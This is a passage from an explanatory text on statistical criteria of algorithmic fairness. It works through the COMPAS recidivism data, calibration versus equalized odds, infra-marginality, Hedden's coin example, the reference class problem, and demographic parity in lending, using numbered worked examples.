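Northpointe's defence depends on the assumption that a label must mean the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that people believe this about ordinary decisions. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. A committee judges each application without regard to sex and correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones. It deems 194 men and 66 women qualified, but only 162 of those men (84%) and 18 of those women (27%) actually are.

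The error rates are equal, but the predictive values differ widely. Researchers who audit employers by sending out matching CVs under male and female names would find no bias here. To equalise the predictive values, the committee would have to favour men, for example by giving them extra points. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks few people would call that fairer, and sees no good reason to judge a court's algorithm by a different standard.

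The example counts against the claim that fairness requires equal predictive values. It is weaker support for requiring equal error rates, and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) says in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness. The example also assumes that the committee reads men's and women's applications equally well, but much of the dispute about risk scores is over whether they assess different groups equally well.

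### Moving both groups to the same point

Hardt and colleagues show how to give an existing tool equal error rates by post-processing, without retraining it. Post-processing changes a finished model's scores, thresholds or labels to meet a fairness rule. To make the adjustment, the designer needs past records of each person's group, label and outcome. Once adjusted, the tool needs only the group and the label.

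The first step is to plot each group as a point on a graph, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. Black defendants in Broward County are at (44.8%, 72.0%) and white defendants are at (23.5%, 52.3%). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

A court can move a group's point by relabelling some of its members at random. If it changes some higher-risk labels to low, both rates shrink in proportion, and the point moves in a straight line towards (0, 0), where the court flags nobody. If it changes some low-risk labels to higher, the point moves towards (100%, 100%), where the court flags everyone. By combining the two changes, the court can reach any point in a four-sided region whose corners are (0, 0), (100%, 100%), the group's original point, and the point it would reach if the court reversed every label. Both groups can reach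 any point where their regions overlap, and the designer picks the one where errors do the least total harm.

In Broward the best point, if both errors count equally, is where the Black group's line towards (0, 0) crosses the white group's line towards (100%, 100%). Let *q* be the share of Black higher-risk defendants whom the court relabels as low risk, and *r* the share of white low-risk defendants whom it relabels as higher risk. Equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates then require

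0.4485(1 − *q*) = 0.2345 + 0.7655*r*

0.7202(1 − *q*) = 0.5228 + 0.4772*r*

The solution is *q* = 14.5% and *r* = 19.4%, or about 316 Black defendants and 311 white defendants.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 38.3% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 38.4% | 47.7% | 38.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 51.0% |
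| Share labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 50.3% | 34.8% | 47.5% |

The Black group's predictive value stays the same because the court removes higher-risk labels at random. The white group's predictive value falls because the newly flagged people come from the low-risk pool, where only 29% reoffended. Overall, the share of correct labels drops from 65.1% to 61.6%.

This solution also depends on how much weight each error gets. If wrongly flagging someone is more than about 1.4 times as bad as missing a reoffender, the least harmful way to equalize the error rates with these labels is to flag nobody. The original labels do worse than flagging nobody once the ratio passes about 1.6. If Blackstone's ratio of ten to one were taken literally, flagging nobody would be better than using either version.

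The ten-point scores would allow better solutions. Random relabelling is as likely to clear a defendant who scored 10 as one who scored 5, whereas a court with the scores could clear the 5s first. Each cut-off gives a point on the graph for each group, and a group's points trace a curve that generally lies above the two straight lines available from the labels alone. The court can choose a different cut-off for each race, though US law may not allow this. Where the curves do not meet at a useful point, the court can switch at random between two cut-offs for one group, so that chance affects only people who score between them. If the court wants only equal opportunity, which here means equal false positive rates, and the scores are fine enough, one fixed cut-off per group will do. Hardt and colleagues tried these methods on American credit scores.

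Even with scores, equal error rates limit both groups to the tool's performance on the group it predicts less accurately. At any given false positive rate, the shared true positive rate can be no higher than the lower of the two that the ROC curves allow.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

Since calibrated scores can't also have equal errors of both kinds, a natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalize one kind. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show what this requires. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they measure errors by average scores. They assume that nobody can improve the scores of the group with the higher error, so the only way to close the gap is to make the other group's scores worse. Their method does this by withholding information. It picks some members of the better-predicted group at random and replaces their scores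 with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people picked at random do reoffend at the base rate.

The two groups from the proof for scores show how much information the court may have to withhold. Reoffenders in both groups averaged 64.4%, but non-reoffenders averaged 35.6% in the first group and 23.7% in the second, whose base rate was 40%. If the court withheld every score in the second group and used the base rate instead, that group's non-reoffenders would average 40%. To raise their average to 35.6%, the court must withhold (35.6 − 23.7)/(40 − 23.7), or 73%, of the group's scores. The average for the second group's reoffenders then falls to 46.6%, while the first group's reoffenders still average 64.4%.

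Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern in income data, where equalizing one kind of error between men and women widened the gap in the other. In a heart-disease dataset, the two groups' weighted errors were already nearly equal, so the method sacrificed little accuracy. The method failed with COMPAS because, even if every white defendant had been given the reoffending rate for white defendants as a score, white non-reoffenders would still have had a lower average score than Black non-reoffenders did.

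The researchers dislike the method because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and makes the other group's scores depend on chance. They also prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors under the same assumptions, and they suggest that in practice it may be better to choose one goal. Reich and Vijaykumar's method avoids the result because it equalizes the errors of labels, not scores. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

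### Equality by making one group worse off

The complaint about harming the better-off group also applies to the repair of the Broward labels. On average, the repair clears 117 Black defendants who did not reoffend and flags 221 white defendants who also did not reoffend. The total number wrongly flagged rises by about 104, even though the rule is meant to protect such people.

A defender can fall back on equal opportunity, which doesn't require the court to change any white defendant's label. Randomly clearing 47.7% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23.5%. That would help 384 people who did not reoffend, but it would also clear 653 who did, and their victims would bear the harm. The court could use the scores to choose more carefully whom to clear.

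Hardt and colleagues would answer that the loss of accuracy gives the decision-maker an incentive to build a better tool. This is plausible for a bank, which loses money on every bad prediction. A court loses much less, and until better data is available, the harm in Broward falls on white defendants who would not have reoffended. Lazar and Stone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. This rule avoids the problem because it requires makers to improve the worse predictions without giving them a reason to make the better ones less accurate.

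### Risk far from the threshold

Error rates have another weakness as a test of how a court treats people, because they average over everyone in the group, including people whose cases are far from the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, and the court knows which. It detains everyone at 60%, whatever their group. The first group has 50 people at each level. Of the 60 who would not reoffend, the court detains 20, so the false positive rate is 33%. The second group has 25 people at 60% and 75 at 20%. The court detains 10 of its 70 non-reoffenders, or 14%. People with the same risk receive the same treatment, but the first group's false positive rate is more than twice the second's.

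Now suppose the police also arrest 100 people from the first group who each have a 5% risk, and the court releases them all. The group's false positive rate drops to 20/155, or 13%, which is below the second group's, even though no decision about the original defendants has changed. The police could therefore lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more low-risk people from that group.

Hellman accepts this objection, so *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* treats a gap only as evidence. Grant, another philosopher whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, defends equalized odds as a requirement but revises it to depend on the risk a person actually poses when the court decides, rather than on what they later do. The court in the example then makes no errors, because it detains everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. This answers the objection, but nobody can check Grant's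 criterion directly against the Broward data, because records show who was rearrested and not anyone's true risk.

Hardt and colleagues concede a related limit, using an example of two lenders. One bases its score partly on the applicant's group, or on a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between the groups. With suitable numbers, both lenders' records of group, score and outcome are statistically identical. Any test that uses only those three facts must therefore give both lenders the same result, although the first seems to be profiling people and the second does not.

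### Long's objection

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. For example, a teacher might grade two sections of a course. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The false positive rate, meaning the share of A papers that wrongly receive a B, is then 10% in the first section (2 of 20) and 40% in the second (4 of 10).

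Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in the second section made the mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish for the other section, because a B there had the same 20% chance of being wrong. If the teacher had graded the first section more harshly and given it 12 Bs, 3 of them mistakes, its false positive rate would be 15%, still well below the second section's 40%. But a B there would have a 25% chance of being wrong, so Filbert would be better off in the second section. Long argues that a gap in false positive rates is not grounds for complaint about the procedure if it gives nobody a reason to prefer another group.

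Defenders of equal error rates can ask what causes the gap in the example. If the teacher grades blind, and the A papers in both sections are equally easy to recognise, the teacher should misjudge about the same share of them in each. The predictive values would then differ, as they do for Lippert-Rasmussen's committee. Unless it is due to chance, a fourfold gap means either that the teacher is harder on the second section or that its A papers look more like B papers. Long imagines moving a paper to the other section, where it would get the same grade. Filbert can instead point out that students who deserve an A are less likely to receive one in the second section.

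Long's comparison seems right for an essay, since the teacher is supposed to judge what is on the page, but it is less convincing for a risk score. Grant points out that living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and default, so a poor person who would do neither has trouble proving it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Such a person can accept that the court would treat anyone with the same file the same way, and still object that people like them end up with worse files.

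Long also traces the intuition that harmless people should face equal risks, whatever their group, to cases where the decision-maker knows who is harmless. If 150 people are all fit for a caving trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of exclusion. A judge does not know which defendants are harmless, so cannot hold a lottery among them. With calibrated scores and different base rates, the judge can equalize false positive rates only by using different thresholds for the two groups, which means detaining some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk.

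The rule can also hurt the group it seems designed to help. Long imagines a programme that pays people with a high risk of rearrest, so that a high-risk label is a benefit. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. Equal false negative rates would too, because COMPAS also flags a larger share of Black reoffenders. This is a strong objection to equalized odds as a universal requirement, but a weak one to Hellman's version, in which a gap matters most when it burdens a group that has suffered injustice.

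Long grants that the false positive rate can matter indirectly. In a community where many harmless people are already in jail, each further mistaken detention may do more damage than it would elsewhere. That greater harm, rather than the rate itself, could justify a higher threshold for the community's members.

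## The case for scores that mean the same in every group

Long's objection to equal error rates rests on a rival idea of fairness, which Northpointe also relied on. Defenders of this idea want a score of seven to correspond to the same risk in every group, and they want people who pose the same risk to face the same threshold. If a seven corresponded to a 60% risk for white defendants and a 50% risk for Black defendants, a judge who treated every seven alike would be harsher on Black defendants than the evidence supports.

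Calibration concerns the score, while the single-threshold rule concerns what a court or bank does with its best estimate of each person's risk. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend the rule but argue that calibration, though generally desirable, does little to ensure fair decisions.

### One threshold for everyone

Their argument weighs the harm of detaining someone, *c*, against the benefit of preventing a crime, *b*. Detaining a person with risk *r* brings an expected gain of *rb* − *c*, which is positive only if *r* is above the threshold *c*/*b*. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%, and if it is four times the harm, the threshold is 25%. The person's group does not appear in the calculation. As long as the harm and benefit are the same for everyone, a court that uses different thresholds for different groups must be using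 the wrong one for at least one group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the right threshold for jailing defendants is a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its discussion of who suffers makes the intended meaning clear.) These thresholds could leave both groups worse off. White defendants with a 20% risk would go to jail without sufficient reason, while Black defendants with a 28% risk would go free. Because most victims of violence know their attacker, Black communities would bear much of the resulting harm.

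They also dispute the claim by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates rewards better data. Using the same records and the 25% threshold, they blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores ranked a pair of Black defendants correctly 57% of the time, down from 76%. Guessing would give 50%. This is a good argument against equalizing false positive rates alone, but the blurred scores would not satisfy full equalized odds, because a court using them would also miss many more Black reoffenders.

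The single-threshold rule assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm, which could justify a higher threshold for them, much as Long allows. They also accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They treat the rule as a starting point and think anyone who departs from it should say which harms or benefits differ.

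The rule applies to risk, which may not match a tool's score. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A court that detained everyone with a 7 or above would therefore be stricter with women, even though it used the same cutoff for both sexes. To hold both sexes to the same level of risk, the court has to take sex into account, which is why Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

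### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A lender can discriminate even if it uses calibrated scores and a single cut-off. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South. Higher-income applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and lower-income applicants a 50% chance, whatever their race or address.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| North, higher income | 60 | 15 |
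| North, lower income | 20 | 5 |
| South, higher income | 5 | 20 |
| South, lower income | 15 | 60 |

The bank ignores income and scores everyone by neighbourhood. Everyone in North gets a score of 80% and everyone in South gets 60%, because those are the shares of applicants in each neighbourhood who would repay. These scores are calibrated, because within each neighbourhood Black and white applicants repay at the same rate. If the bank lends to anyone who scores 75% or more, it approves 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants.

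With income in the score, the same cut-off would approve 65 white applicants and 35 Black applicants. The bank would still make 100 loans, but 90 borrowers would repay instead of 80. By ignoring income, the bank turns away 20 Black applicants who each had a 90% chance of repaying, and it accepts ten more defaults. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores income on purpose, in effect paying to avoid Black customers, and compare the practice to redlining. A designer who forgot to include income would produce the same scores.

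A cruder method is to give everyone their group's base rate. Stewart (2022) points out in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that such scores are calibrated, although an innocent person in the higher-rate group has grounds for complaint. In Broward County, every Black defendant would get 51% and every white defendant 39%. A court that detained everyone scoring above 50% would then detain all the Black defendants and none of the white ones.

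Labels with only two values can hide different thresholds for different groups. Suppose the high-risk label in one group covers 40 people with a 60% risk, and the low-risk label covers 20 people with a 50% risk and 20 with a 10% risk. In another group, the high-risk label covers 20 people with an 80% risk and 20 with a 40% risk, and the low-risk label covers 40 people with a 30% risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 30% of those labeled low risk. Yet a court that detains only people labeled high risk would detain people with a 40% risk in the second group and release people with a 50% risk in the first. Northpointe's evidence of similar predictive values therefore can't establish that a court holds both races to the same standard.

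The single-threshold rule avoids these problems only if the court or bank uses all the relevant information it has. That makes the rule harder to audit than calibration, because an outsider would have to know what the court or bank left out.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only one of the usual group criteria that fairness might require. To rule out a criterion, Hedden looks for a fair predictor that fails it. One such predictor is enough, because every fair predictor must meet any condition that fairness requires.

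In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 50%. It ignores the room, the label is clearly the right evidence to use, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that the predictor doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

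Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. To keep the numbers simple, assume each type of coin lands heads at exactly its labeled rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Positive rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
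| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 31.25% | 48% |

Of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, only calibration holds. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail. Hellman's test fails because the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Thorndike's 1971 rule fails because, for every 10 people whose coins land heads, the predictor picks 12 people in room A and 10 in room B. The impossibility theorems don't account for these failures, because the base rates are equal. The cause is infra-marginality, which here means that most of room B's coins are close calls, while room A's are clearer cases.

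Hedden infers that fairness requires none of the other ten criteria, and that failing them does not make a predictor even slightly unfair. This conclusion covers only predictions, so a court could still use fair predictions unfairly. It is also compatible with Hellman's view, because a gap in error rates may still be evidence of some other fault. The example does not prove that fairness requires calibration. Hedden argues for that separately, on the grounds that without calibration the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups.

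Calibration can require a predictor to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance. A predictor can then be calibrated only if it takes into account which room a coin is in. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would rather give up blindness.

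One objection is that a prediction can't be unfair if nobody acts on it. Hedden replies that one could add prizes and penalties to the example without making it unfair. The random sorting is a more serious limitation. Almost any random split would break the criteria by a little, which is all the argument needs. But chance would completely separate these two sets of coins only about once in 69 billion draws, and it can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one in Broward County, which involved thousands of people. There, race is connected to people's records, whether through policing, poverty or crime itself. Hedden acknowledges that the coin example excludes any such connection. The example therefore refutes the claim that every fair predictor must have equal error rates, but not the narrower claim that fairness requires them when group membership affects the evidence.

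### People and coins

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who accept Hedden's logic but doubt that it matters for machine learning. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, without looking at other coins, but nobody can test a defendant this way, so a risk tool has to infer one person's risk from what other people did. Hedden's example covers only predictions from an individual's own data, and equal error rates might still be necessary for predictions from other people's data.

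Fleisher answers by changing the example. The coins now come from factory runs, and every coin in a run has the same bias. Each coin's label is based on how earlier coins from its run landed. The predictor therefore infers one coin's behaviour from that of others, yet it seems just as fair and still fails the same criteria. Hedden's paper has a similar variation, in which real people with accurate risk scores are randomly assigned to the rooms.

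These examples answer the objection as stated, but inferring one coin's bias from the others is unusually safe in the factory, because every coin in a run has the same bias. By contrast, two defendants with the same file may pose different risks, and a court has to decide which other people to compare them with.

### What a score means for one person

This choice is known as the reference class problem. Hu (2024) uses it against the main argument for calibration in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Each person belongs to many groups, and the same score can correspond to a different risk in each. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups that differ by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20.

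| People with a score of 8 | Share for whom the event occurs |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and age, since the figure is also 80% for Black people and for people aged 35. It is not calibrated by sex, because the figure for men is 92.5%. So calibration by race doesn't establish that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8. COMPAS has the same problem, since its scores match reoffending rates fairly well across races but not across sexes.

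Checking calibration for more groups helps, but only up to a point. Suppose that 70% of the Black men and white women who score 50% reoffend, but only 30% of the Black women and white men with that score do. If the four groups are equally large, the score is calibrated by race and by sex but off by 20 points for each of the four groups. Stewart shows more generally that a score can be calibrated for race and for sex but not for their combinations. Computer scientists have developed methods, called multicalibration, that check many overlapping groups at once. Hu points out that no imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because one can always define a group made up of the people it misjudged.

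Hu also argues that calibration by race would guarantee that a score means the same for any two individuals only if race were the right reference class for each of them. Hu adds that a court that could identify the right class for everyone wouldn't need this guarantee, because it could look up each person's risk directly.

A defender can fall back on a claim about groups, such as that Black and white defendants with the same score pose the same risk on average. That claim is true and useful for an audit, but Hu thinks it offers little comfort to a person whose own score is misleading. The objection doesn't favour equal error rates either, because a group's error rates are no better at showing how a tool treats one member. It also applies, less directly, to the single-threshold rule, because two people have equal risk only relative to the information the court uses, and another fact about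 either of them could change the comparison.

### When miscalibration does harm

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) ask who ends up worse off when a score is miscalibrated. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of wrongful discrimination. Roughly, it requires that someone treat a person worse for belonging to a socially important group, and that either such acts leave the group worse off or the motive is hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

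In the first case, a film service tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy each film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one −1, and staying away 0. Watching a film they have a probability *p* of enjoying is then worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever *p* is above 50%. Ann's scores are accurate, so if all probabilities are equally common, this rule gives her an average of 0.25 per recommendation. The scores for men are miscalibrated. Bob trusts them, so he watches films he was unlikely to enjoy and misses others he would probably have liked. If this happens to men generally, the service discriminates against them.

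Equal error rates would not solve Bob's problem, because some mistakes are more harmful than others. A viewer loses 0.8 on average when wrongly recommended a film they have a 10% chance of enjoying, but only 0.2 when the chance is 40%. If men got the first kind of mistake and women the second, men would lose more even if the error rates were equal.

In their second case, a judge decides on parole using a high-risk or low-risk label. The label has equal error rates for men and women but different predictive values. If the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, men and women who would not reoffend suffer it equally on average. Neither group is worse off and the judge has no hostile motive, so Loi and Heitz find no wrongful discrimination.

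This conclusion depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. With Broward's base rates and a false positive rate of 25% for both races, a court would wrongly detain about 12% of all Black defendants and 15% of all white defendants. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone would require different error rates, and show that it would not require equal predictive values either. In their judge's case, the score can remain calibrated, since the mismatch may come from using a different threshold for each sex. The case is therefore better evidence against requiring predictive parity than against requiring calibrated scores. They suggest that calibration matters most when people use scores to make decisions for themselves. That is plausible, but a judge who reads a miscalibrated score can also misjudge someone's risk.

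Fleisher offers a simpler counterexample. A city is deciding which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in Black homeowners' houses. Because treatment is cheap and lead can poison children, the city gives every house the top score of 10 and treats them all. A 10 means a higher risk for Black homeowners than for others, so the score is miscalibrated, but nobody has reason to complain. A defender of calibration can answer that the 10 is really a decision to treat. The city could give each house an accurate probability, set a very low threshold and treat the same houses.

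### Base rate tracking and Spanning

If full calibration is too strict, fairness might require only part of it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 51% of one group and 39% of another reoffend, the first group's average score should be 12 points higher. In Eva's view, a tool may treat groups differently only to the extent that their behaviour differs. Every calibrated score meets this requirement, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

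Eva supports the weaker rule with an example about car insurance, which Hu reproduces. The insurer gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 5% and those with bad credit 10%. Young drivers have accidents at a rate of 3.75% whatever their credit, while the rate for old drivers is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. The score is miscalibrated by age because young drivers are riskier than old drivers at a score of 5% and less risky at 10%. But if the four groups are equally large, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same base rate, so the score satisfies base rate tracking. Eva considers it fair to both age groups.

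Hu doubts this because credit doesn't predict a young driver's risk. A young driver with bad credit still gets twice the score of one with good credit, and the driver with bad credit isn't helped by the errors cancelling out across the age group. The lender that ignored income, whose scores were calibrated, also satisfies base rate tracking. Fleisher notes that Eva doesn't present base rate tracking as sufficient for fairness.

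Base rate tracking is no easier than calibration to combine with equalized odds. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do, and suppose both are the same in two groups. A group with base rate *p* then has an average score of

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *x* + *p*(*y* − *x*)

The difference between the two groups' average scores is the difference in their base rates multiplied by (*y* − *x*). Base rate tracking requires the difference in average scores to equal the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ, *y* − *x* must be 1, which again only a perfect predictor can achieve. As with calibration, a tool can still satisfy base rate tracking with its score and equalized odds with a separate label.

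Spanning, the condition proposed by Nielsen and Stewart, is much weaker. It requires each group's base rate to lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. This rules out a tool that gives every member of a group a score above the group's reoffending rate. Unlike base rate tracking, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds even when the score is imperfect. The tool in the earlier example flags half of reoffenders and a quarter of non-reoffenders in both groups. If it gives flagged people a score of 70% and everyone else 30%, reoffenders average 50% in both groups and non-reoffenders average 40%, so equalized odds holds. Spanning also holds, because Broward's base rates of 51% and 39% both lie between 30% and 70%.

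Spanning achieves this because it requires very little. A tool that gave each person a score of either 0 or 100% by tossing a fair coin would satisfy it and, in large groups, would have nearly equal error rates, even though it predicted nothing. The coin example doesn't refute Nielsen and Stewart, who offer Spanning as one requirement among several. But Spanning no longer guarantees that a score means the same in every group. In the example with Broward's base rates, a score of 70% would mean a higher risk for Black defendants than for white defendants.

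## Lending and the case for equal approval rates

A bank can use calibrated scores and a single threshold and still approve far fewer applicants from one group than from another. American lending has a long history of such gaps. In the 1930s a federal agency graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps, the origin of the word "redlining". Black neighbourhoods usually got that grade. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in mortgage lending in 1968, and a 1975 law required lenders to disclose where they lent, which gave researchers decades of data.

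This history is useful in class because a rule about addresses, which need not mention race, kept Black families from borrowing and had effects that outlasted the rule. A family that couldn't get a mortgage in 1950 had no house to leave to its children, who then applied for their own loans with less wealth. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, addresses this kind of exclusion more directly than calibration or equal error rates do.

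### A bank with three score bands

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three score bands. People in the same band repay at the same rate, whatever their group. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so a loan to someone whose chance of repaying is *p* brings in *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, on average. That is positive only if *p* is above 80%.

| Score band | Share who repay | Average profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
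|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 0.75 | 500 | 200 |
| Middle | 85% | 0.25 | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 60% | −1.00 | 200 | 500 |

The bank makes the most money by approving the top two bands. It then lends to 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and earns 450 + 225 = 675. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold. But among people who would repay, the bank approves 730 of 850 in group A (86%) and only 445 of 745 in group B (60%).

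### The moral case for equal approval

A defender of demographic parity can accept that group B's applicants are riskier on average and ask why. If earlier lenders kept the group out of home ownership, its members have less wealth to fall back on when they lose a job, so more of them miss payments and get low scores. A bank that lends strictly by score then prolongs the effects of that exclusion, even if none of its staff are prejudiced. Credit also helps people study, start businesses and buy homes, so a refusal today can leave the next generation poorer.

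There is good evidence that people's credit scores depend partly on circumstances they didn't choose. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. The gap was already 95 points at age 25 and was still 92 at age 60. The researchers compared children who moved between places at different ages and estimated that childhood surroundings account for at least 52% of the differences in missed payments between hometowns.

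In the same study, differences in income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the gaps in missed payments, which complicates the argument about wealth. If past exclusion explains much of the rest, it must have worked through more than money. The researchers suggest that children may pick up local habits and expectations about borrowing. They call this idea suggestive and add that it could help explain how events such as the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, a nineteenth-century bank for formerly enslaved people, affected financial behaviour for generations.

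Low expectations can also become self-fulfilling. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) reviews economic models in which two groups start out identical but behave differently because of what people believe about them. If employers expect few skilled applicants from one group, its members have less reason to acquire skills. People who expect lenders to refuse them may likewise see little point in building a good credit record.

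Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity ignores which members of each group get the loans. The bank could approve the best 500 applicants in group A and pick 500 from group B at random. The approval rates would match, but about 128 of the group B borrowers would default, compared with 55 if the bank had chosen the best 500. They also object that the rule can prevent a bank from acting on a perfect prediction. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would want to approve 85% of group A and 74.5% of group B, but demographic parity would require it to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would default.

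The first objection is easy to answer, because a regulator could require careful selection as well as equal rates. The second is harder. A defender of equal approval rates can reply that even a perfect prediction of repayment would reflect past exclusion, so accuracy doesn't settle what is fair. The disagreement is then about what a bank owes and to whom. Equal opportunity is enough if a bank owes equal treatment only to people who would repay, but not if it also owes something to people whose chances of repaying were damaged by earlier lenders. Even someone who agrees that these people are owed something may doubt that a bank with no part in the past exclusion should provide it.

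### Equal rates that help no one

The bank can equalize its approval rates by lending to more people in group B or to fewer in group A. It has the same choice under the equal opportunity criterion.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profit-maximizing threshold | 800 | 500 | 675 |
| Equal approval, lending more to B | 800 | 800 | 375 |
| Equal approval, refusing more of A | 500 | 500 | 600 |
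| Equal opportunity, lending more to B | 800 | about 825 | about 350 |
| Equal opportunity, refusing more of A | about 538 | 500 | about 610 |

The bank could meet demographic parity either by making 300 more loans to group B in the low band, which would lose an average of 1 each, or by giving up group A's 300 loans in the middle band, which earn an average of only 0.25 each. A bank that cared only about profit would refuse those 300 people in group A, although 255 of them would have repaid. Group B would get no additional loans.

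The bank can also satisfy equal opportunity without helping anyone. It already approves 60% of the people in group B who would repay, so it can comply by lowering the same rate in group A to 60%. It would still approve everyone in group A's high band, along with about 38 people from the middle band.

The result depends on the relative size of the groups. If group A were five times as large as group B, with the same proportions in each band, refusing more of group A would cost 375 and lending more to group B would still cost 300, so the bank would lend more. Under demographic parity, the two options cost the same when group A is four times as large as group B. With only three bands the bank does one or the other, but with finer scores it would usually do some of each.

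A rule could instead aim to lower the refusal rate of whichever group is refused more often. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) call this Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls. Using American credit scores, they simulated this rule and one that narrows the gap between groups, gradually giving fairness more weight against the lender's losses. Both rules lowered the approval threshold for Black applicants. The gap-narrowing rule also raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700, while the Rawlsian rule left it almost unchanged. In the three-band example, a bank could satisfy a Rawlsian rule only by lending more to group B.

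### Two comparisons of lending rules

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues compared what several rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. The scores were a kind of FICO score, which American lenders use to judge credit risk, and ranged from 300 to 850. The researchers counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%, so the researchers assumed a lender that makes money only on groups in which at least 82% of borrowers don't default. For this lender, one default cancels the profit on about 4.6 repaid loans, close to the 4 in the three-band example.

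| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Maximum profit (the best threshold for each group) | 100% |
| Race-blind (one threshold for everyone) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
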